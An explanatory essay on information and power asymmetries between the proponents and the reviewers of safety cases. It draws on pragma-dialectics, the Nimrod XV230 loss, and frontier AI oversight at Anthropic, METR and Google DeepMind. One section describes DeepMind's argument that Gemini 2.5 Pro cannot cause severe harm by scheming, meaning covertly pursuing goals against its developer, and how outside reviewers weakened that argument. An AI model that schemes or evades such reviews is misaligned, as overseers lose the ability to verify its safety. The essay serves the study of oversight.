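# Information and power asymmetry in the review of safety cases

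## Safety cases, proponents and challengers

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context of use. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve a safety case before it licenses a facility (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). The British Ministry of Defence asks for one for all the equipment it buys. Since about 2024, the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, have begun to adopt the method too.

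The proponent of a safety case is the organisation that puts it forward, such as a manufacturer, a licensed operator or an AI developer. A challenger is anyone whose role is to test the case, including regulators, independent reviewers, outside evaluators, and claimants who go to court after something has gone wrong. The two rarely have equal information or power. The proponent usually built the system, ran the tests and keeps the records, and it often has some influence over the people who check its work.

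*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Assurance had traditionally meant following specific design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push firms to think through the safety of their own systems. A safety case requires the firm to choose its own methods and explain why they are enough. Safety cases have since spread, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether they make systems safer. Most practitioners think well of them, while critics such as the engineer Nancy Leveson have warned that they can give false assurance.

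### Claim, argument and evidence

The Office for Nuclear Regulation, in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), tells British nuclear inspectors to expect a clear trail from claims through arguments to evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and the top-level claim is the one the whole case is meant to support. Evidence is the facts that support a claim, such as test results, calculations and operating experience. The argument explains why those facts are enough to establish the claim.

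For example, a manufacturer might sell a chemical plant an automatic shutdown system that should close the valves and stop the process when a fault occurs. The manufacturer claims that the system is safe enough to use there. Its evidence is a test in which the system responded correctly to 95 of 100 simulated faults, and the manufacturer holds the test records. To connect this evidence to the claim, the argument must show at least that the simulated faults resemble the faults the plant will really have, and that the plant can tolerate a system that fails on about one fault in twenty.

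The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. Feakins and colleagues point to a published framework for frontier AI that places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, without an argument linking the two. An argument can also fail even when its conclusion is true. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed part of the AI company Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Some of its evidence came from an internal survey on use of the model. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents and that its questions were too coarse to show much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR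 would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because other evidence, including its own evaluations, supported the conclusion.

One of the challenger's two basic tools is the critical question, a standard question that tests a known weak point in a type of argument. For example, the manufacturer of the shutdown system infers performance in the real plant from a sample of tests, so the challenger asks whether the 100 simulated faults match the faults that occur in this plant. The Office for Nuclear Regulation gives its inspectors a list of ten useful questions of a similar kind, including whether each piece of evidence matches "the real world situation".

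A defeater goes further than a question, because it is a doubt that, if it holds, undermines a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. Suppose that the test included five power failures and the system missed all five but handled every other fault, and that in the real plant three faults in ten are power failures. The system would then respond correctly to only about seven real faults in ten, although the test result of 95 out of 100 would still be accurate. This defeater undermines the step from evidence to claim, but not the evidence. A forged test log would undermine the evidence itself.

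Reviewers can search for defeaters methodically, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) did in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They reviewed a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two reviewers each took one branch of the argument, examined every element in it, criticised each other's findings, and marked the resulting defeaters on a copy of the argument. They considered confidence sufficient only when no credible doubt remained that could change the conclusion.

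### Who writes, who reviews and who decides

Usually, the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the organisation checks it, and someone with authority then decides. Sometimes the same body both reviews and decides.

British nuclear licensing divides the roles most clearly. The licensed operator must produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and is legally responsible for the result. The people in charge of running the facility should own the document and understand it. Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation assess the case, and the regulator grants or withholds permission. The regulator prescribes no format, but expects the operator to show that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable, the test in British health and safety law. It also expects the operator to agree a schedule of submissions in advance, so that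 the regulator can influence the design while the operator still has options.

In civil aircraft certification, the manufacturer applies for a type certificate and has to show that its design meets airworthiness rules written by the authority. The authority, which is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in Europe, decides whether to issue the certificate. The manufacturer's safety analyses are part of how it shows compliance, but there need not be a single document called a safety case. The FAA also authorises some of the manufacturers' own employees to check compliance on its behalf, so the proponent pays some of the reviewers.

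British military aircraft have safety cases, and the Nimrod's became notorious after the Royal Air Force lost one of the aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 and 14 servicemen died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, whose 2009 review the Office for Nuclear Regulation excerpts for its inspectors, found that the Nimrod's operators at their home base had not known that the original safety case existed. Only one computer terminal, at a site of the contractor BAE Systems, gave full access to it.

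In frontier AI, the proponent often fills all three roles and decides whether to add outsiders. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, the company's own experts draft a risk report, which serves much the same purpose as a safety case but covers several models at once. Colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only when the company relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose much of the risk.

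Anthropic also selects the outside reviewers, though the Trust must approve the choice. The company has committed to a full outside review in two situations: when the Trust requests one, or when a report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and the report's public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusion. Anthropic states in its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all frontier developers and determine which safety arguments are adequate.

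### Two kinds of asymmetry

Information asymmetry exists when the proponent knows things relevant to the safety claim that the challenger does not. Power asymmetry exists when one party can penalize the other for what it asks or concludes, or can decide whether the review happens. The two are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but either can exist alone.

Suppose a manufacturer gives a state inspector only a summary of the shutdown tests, 95 out of 100, and declines to hand over the records. The inspector draws a public salary and has the legal power to reject the system without losing anything. But because of this information asymmetry, the inspector cannot find out about the five power failures and so cannot tell how good the system really is.

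Now suppose a small consultancy reviews the same system. It has every test record, and its engineers can see that the system missed all the power failures. But the manufacturer pays for the review and for most of the consultancy's other work, and an unfavourable report would probably end the relationship, so the consultancy cannot afford to refuse its approval. This is power asymmetry, and more data would not fix it, because the consultancy already knows what is wrong.

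A regulator can also hold power over the proponent. A nuclear operator that needs a permit, for example, has good reason to answer its regulator's questions fully. Frontier AI developers mostly face no such regulator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that when developers let outsiders see non-public information, they typically do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. The developer therefore holds both the information and much of the power over the review, and a reviewer has to bargain with it for access.

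Anthropic's policy addresses information asymmetry by promising reviewers a copy of the report with only legally required redactions. It addresses power asymmetry separately, by excluding reviewers with a financial interest in the company and teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on work for Anthropic and similar companies. These commitments are voluntary, and the company can amend them.

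### Starting from the proponent's document

Information and power asymmetries arise wherever one organisation inspects another. Safety cases make them acute because the author sets the starting point for the challenger's review. The author chooses which hazards to discuss, which tests to cite and how to word the top-level claim, whereas under a rulebook the regulator at least chooses the questions.

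Proponents can be selective without being dishonest. The Office for Nuclear Regulation warns of a "good news culture", in which authors play down difficulties, and the expert judgement they rely on usually favours the claim. It advises assuming that a plant is unsafe until proved otherwise. Haddon-Cave observed that safety case authors tend to argue that a platform is safe when they should be examining what might make it unsafe.

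The review of Google DeepMind's safety case shows how much information reviewers can lack when they start from the proponent's document. The company had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals that conflict with its developer's intentions). It said a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances, to do this. Tests indicated that the model lacked both. Barrett and colleagues, six people who each gave about a day a week for three months, worked mainly from the published paper. It did not define severe harm, so they had to supply a definition (losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident). They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has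 roughly 185,000 employees. They also lacked the company's hazard analysis, if there was one, and spent much of their effort reconstructing what they did not have. They write that with closer contact they might have rejected the case early on and asked for the missing material.

The reviewers still seriously weakened the safety case using public facts. One premise was that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which the company inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers answered with two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a botched software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million after 45 minutes of erroneous orders. Neither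 accident required stealth. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold, but CrowdStrike's exceeds it, and one counterexample is enough to cast doubt on a premise that such harm cannot happen. The test results were harder to judge from outside. The reviewers rated them as weak support for the claim that the model lacked the relevant abilities in real deployment, partly because they could not establish what system the company had tested or how it would run in use.

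An outside body can avoid the proponent's framing by writing the assessment itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) was a pilot of this approach, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. It assessed the risk that AI agents used inside those companies might go rogue. But the evidence about what goes on inside a company still has to come largely from that company.

There is still a serious case for having the proponent write the first draft. Buhl and colleagues argue that developers' better information is a reason to prefer safety cases to fixed rules for frontier AI, because safety cases make the party that knows most responsible for working out what is safe. That seems right about who should write the case, but it doesn't help the challenger, who must check the case without the proponent's knowledge. Buhl and colleagues accept that inadequate cases may sometimes pass because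 review depends on judgement, and they conclude from other industries that safety cases need a capable review body to achieve their goals.

Pragma-dialectics, a theory of argumentation, describes how people can settle a difference of opinion on the merits of the arguments. It sets out conditions that the participants and their circumstances must meet. Four of these conditions bear directly on safety cases: willingness, competence, access and freedom from pressure.

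## The higher-order conditions of critical discussion

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst began developing pragma-dialectics at the University of Amsterdam in the 1970s. The "pragma" comes from pragmatics, the study of how people use language, and "dialectics" refers to the exchange between someone who defends an opinion and someone who doubts it. Their central idea is the critical discussion, an idealised exchange in which two parties resolve a difference of opinion on the merits of the arguments. They meant it as a standard for judging real arguments and did not expect people to argue that way naturally.

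The parties to a dispute resolve it only if the doubter drops the doubt because the arguments have answered it, or the defender withdraws the claim because they have not. A vote, a judge's verdict or exhaustion can settle a dispute without removing anyone's doubts. A permit, for example, settles whether a reactor may run, but not whether the operator has answered the inspectors' doubts.

### Stages and rules

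*The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (van Eemeren and Garssen, 2023) divides an ideal critical discussion into confrontation, opening, argumentation and concluding stages. In the example of the chemical plant's shutdown system, the manufacturer claims in the confrontation stage that the system is safe enough, and an inspector doubts it. In the opening stage, they agree on what both will take for granted, such as how many failures the plant can tolerate. In the argumentation stage, the manufacturer defends the claim with its test results and the inspector criticises the defence. In the concluding stage, they decide whether the defence has succeeded.

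Most safety reviews start from a finished document, not a conversation. Pragma-dialecticians analyse a one-sided text as if its author were answering an imagined rational critic, as Hitchcock (2003) explains in a review of *Advances in Pragma-Dialectics*. A safety case fits that description well. Until a real challenger arrives, the manufacturer both chooses the imagined critic's doubts and answers them.

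Ten rules govern the discussion, and two of them matter most for safety review. Under the Freedom Rule, the parties "may not prevent each other from advancing standpoints or calling standpoints into question". Under the Obligation to Defend Rule, someone who puts forward a standpoint "may not refuse to defend this standpoint when requested to do so". An inspector who doubts that the shutdown system is safe enough is entitled to a defence without having to believe or show that it is dangerous.

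Van Eemeren and Garssen define a fallacy as any move that breaks one of the rules of the discussion. Between 1996 and 2008, they and their colleague Bert Meuffels tested whether ordinary people share this sense of what is unfair. Participants read short dialogues, some with a fallacy and some with a similar but legitimate move, and rated how reasonable one contribution was from 1 to 7. They rated 23 of the 24 types of fallacy below the neutral midpoint, the exception being the reply that the critic has behaved no better. Repeat studies used participants from the Netherlands, Britain, Germany, Spain and Indonesia. So people seem to be fairly good at recognising an unfair move when it is visible to them.

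### The conditions behind the rules

The rules are not enough on their own. In *A code of conduct for reasonable discussants*, a chapter of *A Systematic Theory of Argumentation* (2003), van Eemeren and Grootendorst call the rules "first-order" conditions and add that there must also be people "prepared to play the game by these rules". They had already set out what else a critical discussion needs in *Reconstructing Argumentative Discourse* (1993), written with the American communication scholars Sally Jackson and Scott Jacobs. The four called these requirements higher-order conditions and divided them into two groups.

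Second-order conditions concern the participants' attitudes and abilities. The parties must "wish to resolve, and not merely to settle, the disagreement", and be ready to change their minds if their opinions fail under criticism. They also need skill in reasoning. Hicks (1997), in *Subjectivity and Governance in Procedural Theories of Argument*, quotes the book's requirement that arguers "reason validly", "take into account multiple lines of argument", and weigh arguments that point in different directions.

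Third-order conditions concern the circumstances in which people argue. An open-minded and skilful person may still be in no position to object. The parties must therefore be "enabled to claim the rights and responsibilities" that go with their roles. Taboo subjects, unfair time limits and relations of authority can prevent this. *Pragma-Dialectic's Necessary Conditions for a Critical Discussion* (Zenker, 2007) includes freedom to speak one's mind, the absence of authority relationships and equal time in its list of conditions.

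Neither Zenker's list nor the conditions that Hicks and Hitchcock report include access to information. The closest passage in the 1993 book is an admission that people argue under "some degree of inequality in power and resources". People who apply the theory to safety review extend it by treating access as a condition, and they also have to adapt the other three conditions.

| Condition | In pragma-dialectics | When applied to safety review |
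|---|---|---|
| Willingness | Second-order: the parties want to resolve the difference and are ready to be wrong | The challenger is ready to doubt the safety claim |
| Competence | Second-order: the parties can reason validly and weigh several lines of argument | The challenger also has the technical knowledge to judge the evidence |
| Access | Not listed | The challenger can get the facts that bear on the claim |
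| Freedom from pressure | Third-order: the parties can speak freely, and neither has authority over the other | Nobody can penalise the challenger for its questions or conclusions |

The theorists could do without access because their two parties agree on starting points before they argue, and the doubter can judge every argument on that basis. In a safety review, one party often has the most important facts in its own files, so the other cannot tell whether the starting points are true or what they leave out. Access belongs with the third-order conditions because it depends on the reviewer's circumstances, not on anything about the reviewer as a person.

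The competence condition needs a smaller extension to cover expertise. The abilities in the 1993 book are abilities to argue, and someone can argue well without knowing anything about relays. But there is a precedent for including expertise in research Hitchcock describes, by Dale Brashers, Stephen Haas and Judith Neidig, on patients who try to persuade reluctant doctors to prescribe an experimental drug. The researchers treated the patients' lack of medical knowledge as a failure of the higher-order conditions.

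The condition of freedom from pressure, by contrast, has to be narrower. If it ruled out all authority between the parties, no regulator could take part in a critical discussion, since the power to refuse a licence is authority over the applicant. Safety review needs that authority, but pressure on the person who is supposed to ask the questions damages the review.

The theorists also asked both parties to be indifferent to who wins, which no manufacturer with a product to sell will be. The conditions for safety review therefore apply mainly to the challenger, which makes sense if the aim is to find out how much weight the challenger's acceptance deserves.

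The philosopher Jürgen Habermas described a similar ideal in the early 1970s. In his "ideal speech situation", everyone has an equal chance to make and question claims, and only the better argument influences the result. He used it to explain what makes a claim true or right, which is roughly that people would agree on it under those conditions. Pragma-dialecticians instead treat agreement as provisional, lasting only until someone raises a better objection, and they think doubt drives the growth of knowledge. Their view is closer to how a safety case works, because new operating experience can reopen a case that everyone had accepted. The distinction between rules and conditions is also useful here, because a review can fail even if nobody breaks a rule.

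### Unmet conditions and fallacies

If the manufacturer tells the inspector that she will lose her job if she asks another awkward question, the threat is a fallacy because it breaks the Freedom Rule. If she asks anyway and the manufacturer refuses to answer, the manufacturer breaks the Obligation to Defend Rule.

Suppose that she never asks, because she knows who pays her and has seen what happened to her predecessor. Nobody has threatened her. The manufacturer has not breached its duty to defend its claim, since that duty begins only when someone requests a defence. She has not broken a rule by keeping quiet, because the Freedom Rule gives her a right to raise doubts but no duty to do so. An analyst who checked the whole exchange for fallacies might find none.

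The same goes for a reviewer who does not know enough to ask. Van Eemeren and his colleagues tested how people judge contributions to a dialogue, and an unasked question is not a contribution. Pragma-dialecticians also deliberately study what people commit themselves to in speech or writing, and leave private thoughts to psychologists. This is a sensible way to study texts, but it excludes a reviewer's reasons for staying silent. Van Eemeren and van Haaften (2023) write in *The Making of Argumentation Theory* that explaining how something other than argument, such as emotional pressure, ends a difference of opinion is not a primary task for argumentation theorists.

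The 1993 book uses the idea of a disagreement space, meaning everything in an exchange that someone could in principle challenge. The communication scholar Dale Hample, whose work Hitchcock also reviews, studied a related problem in the Inquisition. The inquisitors presupposed guilt and wanted a confession, so the accused and their attorneys could not challenge the central claim. Hample therefore proposed a "possible disagreement space", which contains what institutions and power leave open to dispute. It lies between everything that is arguable in theory and what people actually dispute. A safety reviewer whose contract covers only the test summary also has a small possible disagreement space, though for a much less sinister reason.

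The manufacturer may still have broken a rule in its safety case. Under the Argument Scheme Rule, a defence is conclusive only if it applies a suitable type of argument correctly, and inferring a system's performance from an unrepresentative sample of faults misapplies the argument. But only someone who knows which faults the system missed and which faults the plant has can point this out, so the rule does not help in a review where nobody can invoke it.

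### Four reviewers of one safety case

The shutdown system handled 95 of the 100 simulated faults, but it would miss about three in ten real faults because it fails whenever the power does. Suppose four reviewers each assess the safety case alone, and each lacks one of the four conditions but fully meets the other three.

All four work through the same standard form. Its questions are whether the manufacturer tested the version it sells and whether the simulated faults cover every kind of fault the plant has recorded. The manufacturer truthfully answers yes to both. The form then has space for further questions.

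Anna lacks the willingness that critical discussion requires. She has the complete test log, knows control systems well and cannot lose her post over the result. But she has recommended this type of system for years and regards the review as a formality. She checks only that the successes in the log add up to 95, and does not ask which faults the system missed.

Ben lacks competence. He badly wants to find any problem there is. He goes straight to the five misses and sees that they are all power failures. But he does not know that a test result carries over to a plant only if the plant's mix of faults is similar to the test's. He therefore takes the five misses in a hundred at face value and does not ask how often the power fails in this plant.

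Clara is sceptical and expert, and nobody can punish her, but she has access only to the summary. The summary includes the total and a statement that the test covered every kind of fault on the plant's list. She cannot ask "Why did the system miss every power failure?" because she doesn't know that it did. In principle she could refuse to accept anything until she has seen the log, arguing that the burden of proof is on the manufacturer, but nothing in the summary gives her reason to think the log would change her mind.

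David lacks freedom from pressure. He has read the log, compared it with the plant's history and worked out that the system will miss three faults in ten. But most of his income comes from the manufacturer, so he does not ask, "Will you correct this before I sign?"

Each reviewer leaves the space for further questions blank and ticks "accepted". The four completed forms are identical.

David comes closest to breaking a rule, since he signs something he does not believe. But nobody could discover this from the form, because a fifth reviewer who met all four conditions and was assessing a different system that did work would have handed in the same form.

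The differences are all outside the exchange, and some are easier to document than others. A list of the papers each reviewer saw would distinguish Clara from the rest, and David's accounts would show that he depends on the manufacturer. Ben's qualifications might distinguish him too. Anna's attitude is the hardest to detect, because her records, training and independence are all in order. In this example the circumstances can be documented but the attitude can't, which is one good reason to keep the two kinds of higher-order condition apart.

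Knowing that something went wrong would not be enough to fix it either. Sending everyone the full test log would help only Clara, a course in reliability engineering would help only Ben, and paying David from public funds would make no difference to Anna.

### What an acceptance is worth

The example supports a general argument that acceptance carries little weight when a condition fails:

1. A reviewer's acceptance is good evidence that a safety case is sound only if the reviewer would probably have objected had it been unsound.
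2. The reviewer would probably have objected to a given flaw only if she would have asked the question that exposes it and acted on the answer.
3. To do that, she needs to be willing to doubt the case, competent to see what matters, able to get the relevant facts, and free to object.
4. In this review, at least one of these was missing with respect to that flaw.
5. So she would probably not have objected even if the flaw had been there.
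6. So her acceptance is little evidence that the flaw is absent.

The first premise is a general point about evidence and does not depend on pragma-dialectics. A smoke alarm's silence is little evidence of safety if the alarm would also have stayed silent during a fire. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of every 100 shutdown systems have a serious hidden flaw, and that a fully equipped reviewer accepts 90% of the sound systems and 10% of the flawed ones. She then accepts 72 sound systems and 2 flawed ones, so a system she has accepted has only about a 3% chance of being flawed. A reviewer like Anna, Ben, Clara or David accepts flawed systems as readily as sound ones. At the same 90% rate, that reviewer accepts 72 sound systems and 18 flawed ones, so the chance of a flaw after acceptance is still 20%, as it was before the review.

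The second premise has exceptions, since a reviewer may find a flaw by chance while looking for something else. These exceptions are too rare to matter much.

The third premise is the easiest to overstate, because a reviewer who lacks access in general may still be able to find a particular flaw. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case worked mainly from the published paper, which was enough for them to undermine one of the case's premises with two well-known software accidents. The argument therefore has to consider each flaw, or at least each kind of flaw, separately. Clara's signature is some evidence that the manufacturer's summary is coherent, but no evidence about what the log contains.

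The conclusion also does not imply that the system is unsafe, because a safe system can receive a worthless review. And it applies much more to acceptances than to objections. If Ben, with his poor grasp of statistics, noticed that the plant's power fails every week, other people could check his point without knowing anything about him. They cannot check an acceptance this way, because it reports only that the reviewer looked for problems and found none, so its value depends entirely on the reviewer's ability to find them.

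### Objections to the argument

An obvious objection is that no real discussion meets the conditions, because everyone is a little stubborn, short of time or dependent on somebody. If acceptance lost its weight whenever a condition failed, no acceptance would ever have had any weight, which is absurd.

The theorists concede the factual part of this. The 1993 book grants that people who disagree usually care who wins, lack some of the skills they need and argue on unequal terms. Hitchcock, reviewing later work by Jackson, notes that such conditions "are rarely met in practice". Pragma-dialecticians have disagreed about what this implies. Zenker spelled out a strict reading, without necessarily endorsing it, on which the theory does not properly apply to a text written in circumstances that fail a condition. That would exclude nearly every safety review. The 1993 book instead uses the ideal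 as a template, so a threat is still a fallacy even when the threatened party would not have listened anyway.

Zenker asked whether the rules are sufficient for a critical discussion or only necessary, and the answer was that they are not sufficient. Defining a critical discussion requires filling this gap, but detecting fallacies does not. Deciding how far to trust a reviewer's signature is not a matter of detecting fallacies, since none of the four forms contains one, so it also requires filling the gap. Feteris, who taught in the same Amsterdam department, also agreed in *Commentary on Hicks* (1997) that certain higher-order conditions are necessary for a critical discussion.

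The absurd conclusion follows only if the smallest shortfall removes all of an acceptance's value. The argument doesn't require this, because the conditions can be met to different degrees and the weight of an acceptance can vary accordingly. Suppose a reviewer has only part of the test log and catches half of the flawed systems. She accepts 72 sound systems and 10 flawed ones, so about 12% of the systems she accepts are flawed, compared with 3% for a fully equipped reviewer and 20% for David. Readers who can't tell whether a reviewer is fully equipped or like David, and think the two equally likely, should also put the chance of a flaw at about 12%, so their uncertainty reduces the weight of an acceptance as much as the missing part of the log does.

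A high degree of access should not be too reassuring, though. A reviewer can have 99% of the records and still lack the page that lists the power failures.

Hicks raises a different worry, taken partly from the philosopher Robert Maier, that pragma-dialecticians assume suitable arguers instead of explaining where they come from. People become open-minded and self-critical through a good deal of training and discipline, and Hicks thinks that taking part in critical discussion can help. This doesn't count against the argument about acceptance, but it means that a safety regime has to produce willing and competent reviewers rather than count on finding them.

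The most practical objection is that institutions can make up for missing conditions. A well-designed process might get good results from flawed people with limited time. Jackson developed this idea into a method, which Hitchcock summarises as studying how people actually argue in some setting, comparing this with the ideal, identifying the features a designer can alter, and then observing what changes.

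Jackson applied the method to classrooms, where the teacher's authority, the fear of looking foolish, low confidence and lack of time all discourage students from disagreeing. Of three computer-based designs that Jackson described, those that gave students more chances to disagree and reduced inequality were the most useful for learning. But one system, Virtual Peer, showed students an argument for a different answer after they had answered a physics problem, and they were as likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one as the reverse. Virtual Peer gave students something to disagree with but didn't teach them the physics, which suggests that a design can repair one condition without repairing the others.

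The study of patients and doctors suggests that the weaker party can do little from inside the exchange. Brashers, Haas and Neidig collected eleven strategies that adults with HIV or AIDS said they would use on a reluctant doctor, and argued that these strategies made up for the missing conditions. Hitchcock thinks only three of them did, including establishing one's own expertise and asking for the doctor's counterarguments. Others were bargaining, such as threatening to find a new doctor, which might well get the patient the prescription but would settle the difference without resolving it. None of the strategies dealt with the shortage of time. Because the study asked people what they would say, it shows less about what works than a study of real consultations would.

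Institutions can nevertheless compensate, though not by adding reviewers like these four. Suppose the plant's owner, worried about relying on one person, hires all four, and they all accept the safety case. Each of them would have signed whether or not the flaw was there, so the chance of a flaw is still 20%.

The result could be different if the owner put them in a room together. David is afraid to mention the power failures, and Clara, who could speak freely, doesn't know about them. If David quietly showed her the log, or Ben remarked how odd it is that all five misses were power failures, the group would know enough to ask the right question. The same four people, with the same weaknesses, would then probably reject the system. But the owner would have to arrange for the facts to reach someone who can use them, which is harder than adding another signature.

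## Willingness to doubt a safety case

A manufacturer that wants its product to pass can still be willing to have its safety claim doubted. It is willing if it lets others test the claim and would withdraw it if the test went badly. A challenger is willing if she looks for doubts, presses them, and would accept the claim once the manufacturer has answered them.

A challenger must be open to persuasion, which is easy to forget because a reviewer who never approves anything looks rigorous. Suppose again that 20 out of every 100 shutdown systems have a serious hidden flaw. If a reviewer rejects all 100, the chance that a rejected system has a flaw is 20%, the same as before her review, so her rejection alone gives other people no information about whether a system is flawed.

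Willingness to doubt a safety case is also different from honesty. Suppose the engineer who designed a shutdown system believes in it and gives the inspector the whole test log. The inspector points out that the system missed all five power failures in the test. The engineer replies that the test rig must have been faulty. When a second rig gives the same result, she says that power failures in real plants are less abrupt. She is being honest, but no result would persuade her to withdraw the claim, so she isn't really letting anyone test it. The inspector could have found this out by asking her before the test which result would change her mind. A dishonest company, by contrast, may hide a bad result because it knows the claim has failed.

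### The Nimrod safety case

Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in flight, killing the 14 servicemen on board. Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most probably overflowed during the refuelling and met a hot-air duct in a bay of the fuselage (executive summary available in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). The crew could not reach the bay, and it had no automatic fire suppression. The manufacturers had created the danger in stages, fitting the first duct in about 1969, adding to the hot-air system in about 1979 and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

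Regulations of September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft, so that engineers would find dangers like this before an accident. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the extracts from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and its customer, the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

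Haddon-Cave found that these people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The flying record was some evidence of safety, but about 20 of those 30 years came before the manufacturer fitted the permanent refuelling equipment. The air force had also been using its ageing Nimrods much harder since the late 1990s. Anyone ready to doubt the claim would have asked how far the record still applied to the aircraft.

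BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards in the Nimrod safety case "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot-air duct, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job properly. Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved, which was a failure of honesty. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers that the sign-off took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

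BAE's silence explains why its listeners felt reassured, but not why they had neglected the reports, which they could have read without special access or rare expertise. The project team did not read them carefully. QinetiQ sent a badly briefed representative to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

The project team's conduct in the third phase is stronger evidence about its attitude, because it now had to grade the hazards that BAE had left open, so H73 was not hidden from it. It graded the risk from H73 "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the head of the team later said the analysis had rated an explosion in the bay "improbable" and that a higher rating would have led to further action. In November 2004, four months before the work ended, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought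 should have been a "wake up call".

Unwillingness to doubt the Nimrod safety case was one of several causes. Haddon-Cave also criticised the project team's competence as a customer, and the Ministry was cutting costs and reorganising at the time. The Nimrod case doesn't show how much difference willingness alone would have made. But disclosure alone would not have been enough, since the team had the fatal hazard in front of it and dismissed it. The people involved need not have been callous. Haddon-Cave rejected the coroner's remark that the Ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety" and attributed the fundamental problems to structure, culture and procedure.

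BAE Systems accepted full responsibility and apologised in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), the day after the review came out. The company described its failings as lapses in applying its own processes and procedures, but Haddon-Cave had also questioned its ethical culture.

### Leveson's objection

Haddon-Cave thought that the military had misused a good tool. He called safety cases "invaluable" in his 2017 speech, and his review recommended that the Ministry keep them in a slimmer form. Nancy Leveson thinks that the tool itself encourages the misuse. Her 2016 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, begins with how regulators differ in deciding that a system is safe enough and in the evidence they require. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), her criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's and include confirmation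 bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret doubtful evidence as support for it.

An engineer asked to show that a system is safe starts with the conclusion. The engineer collects the tests that went well, because those support it, and treats an ambiguous result as a pass. The regulator then reads the finished document and starts to think like its author. Andrew Rae, summarising Leveson's view on a mailing list for safety engineers in 2014, wrote that regulators end up with the presenter's mindset when they should be acting as adversaries. All of this can happen without anyone lying. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, wrote researchers had shown that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

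Critics of safety cases often cite the Nimrod aircraft. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses it to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. That description is fair, but it is weak evidence that another method would have worked better. The Nimrod's three design flaws were introduced between 1969 and 1989, and safety cases did not become compulsory until 2002. The air force's earlier checks had let the aircraft fly with one or more of these flaws for about three decades.

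Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who advocate safety cases, reject certain criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that firms write safety cases only at the end of development. But they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible and deserves consideration.

Others doubt that the problem has much to do with safety cases. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, answered Rae by asking why the engineers who check compliance in civil aviation on the regulator's behalf "don't suffer from it in spades". Many of them work for the manufacturer whose product they are checking, so they have at least as much reason to favour approval. This is a good point, because wanting a product to pass can distort anyone's judgement, whether they are writing an argument or checking a product against rules. But Ladkin assumed that civil aviation had escaped the problem. Investigators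 criticised the use of manufacturers' employees to check compliance after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the first of which happened nearly five years after he wrote.

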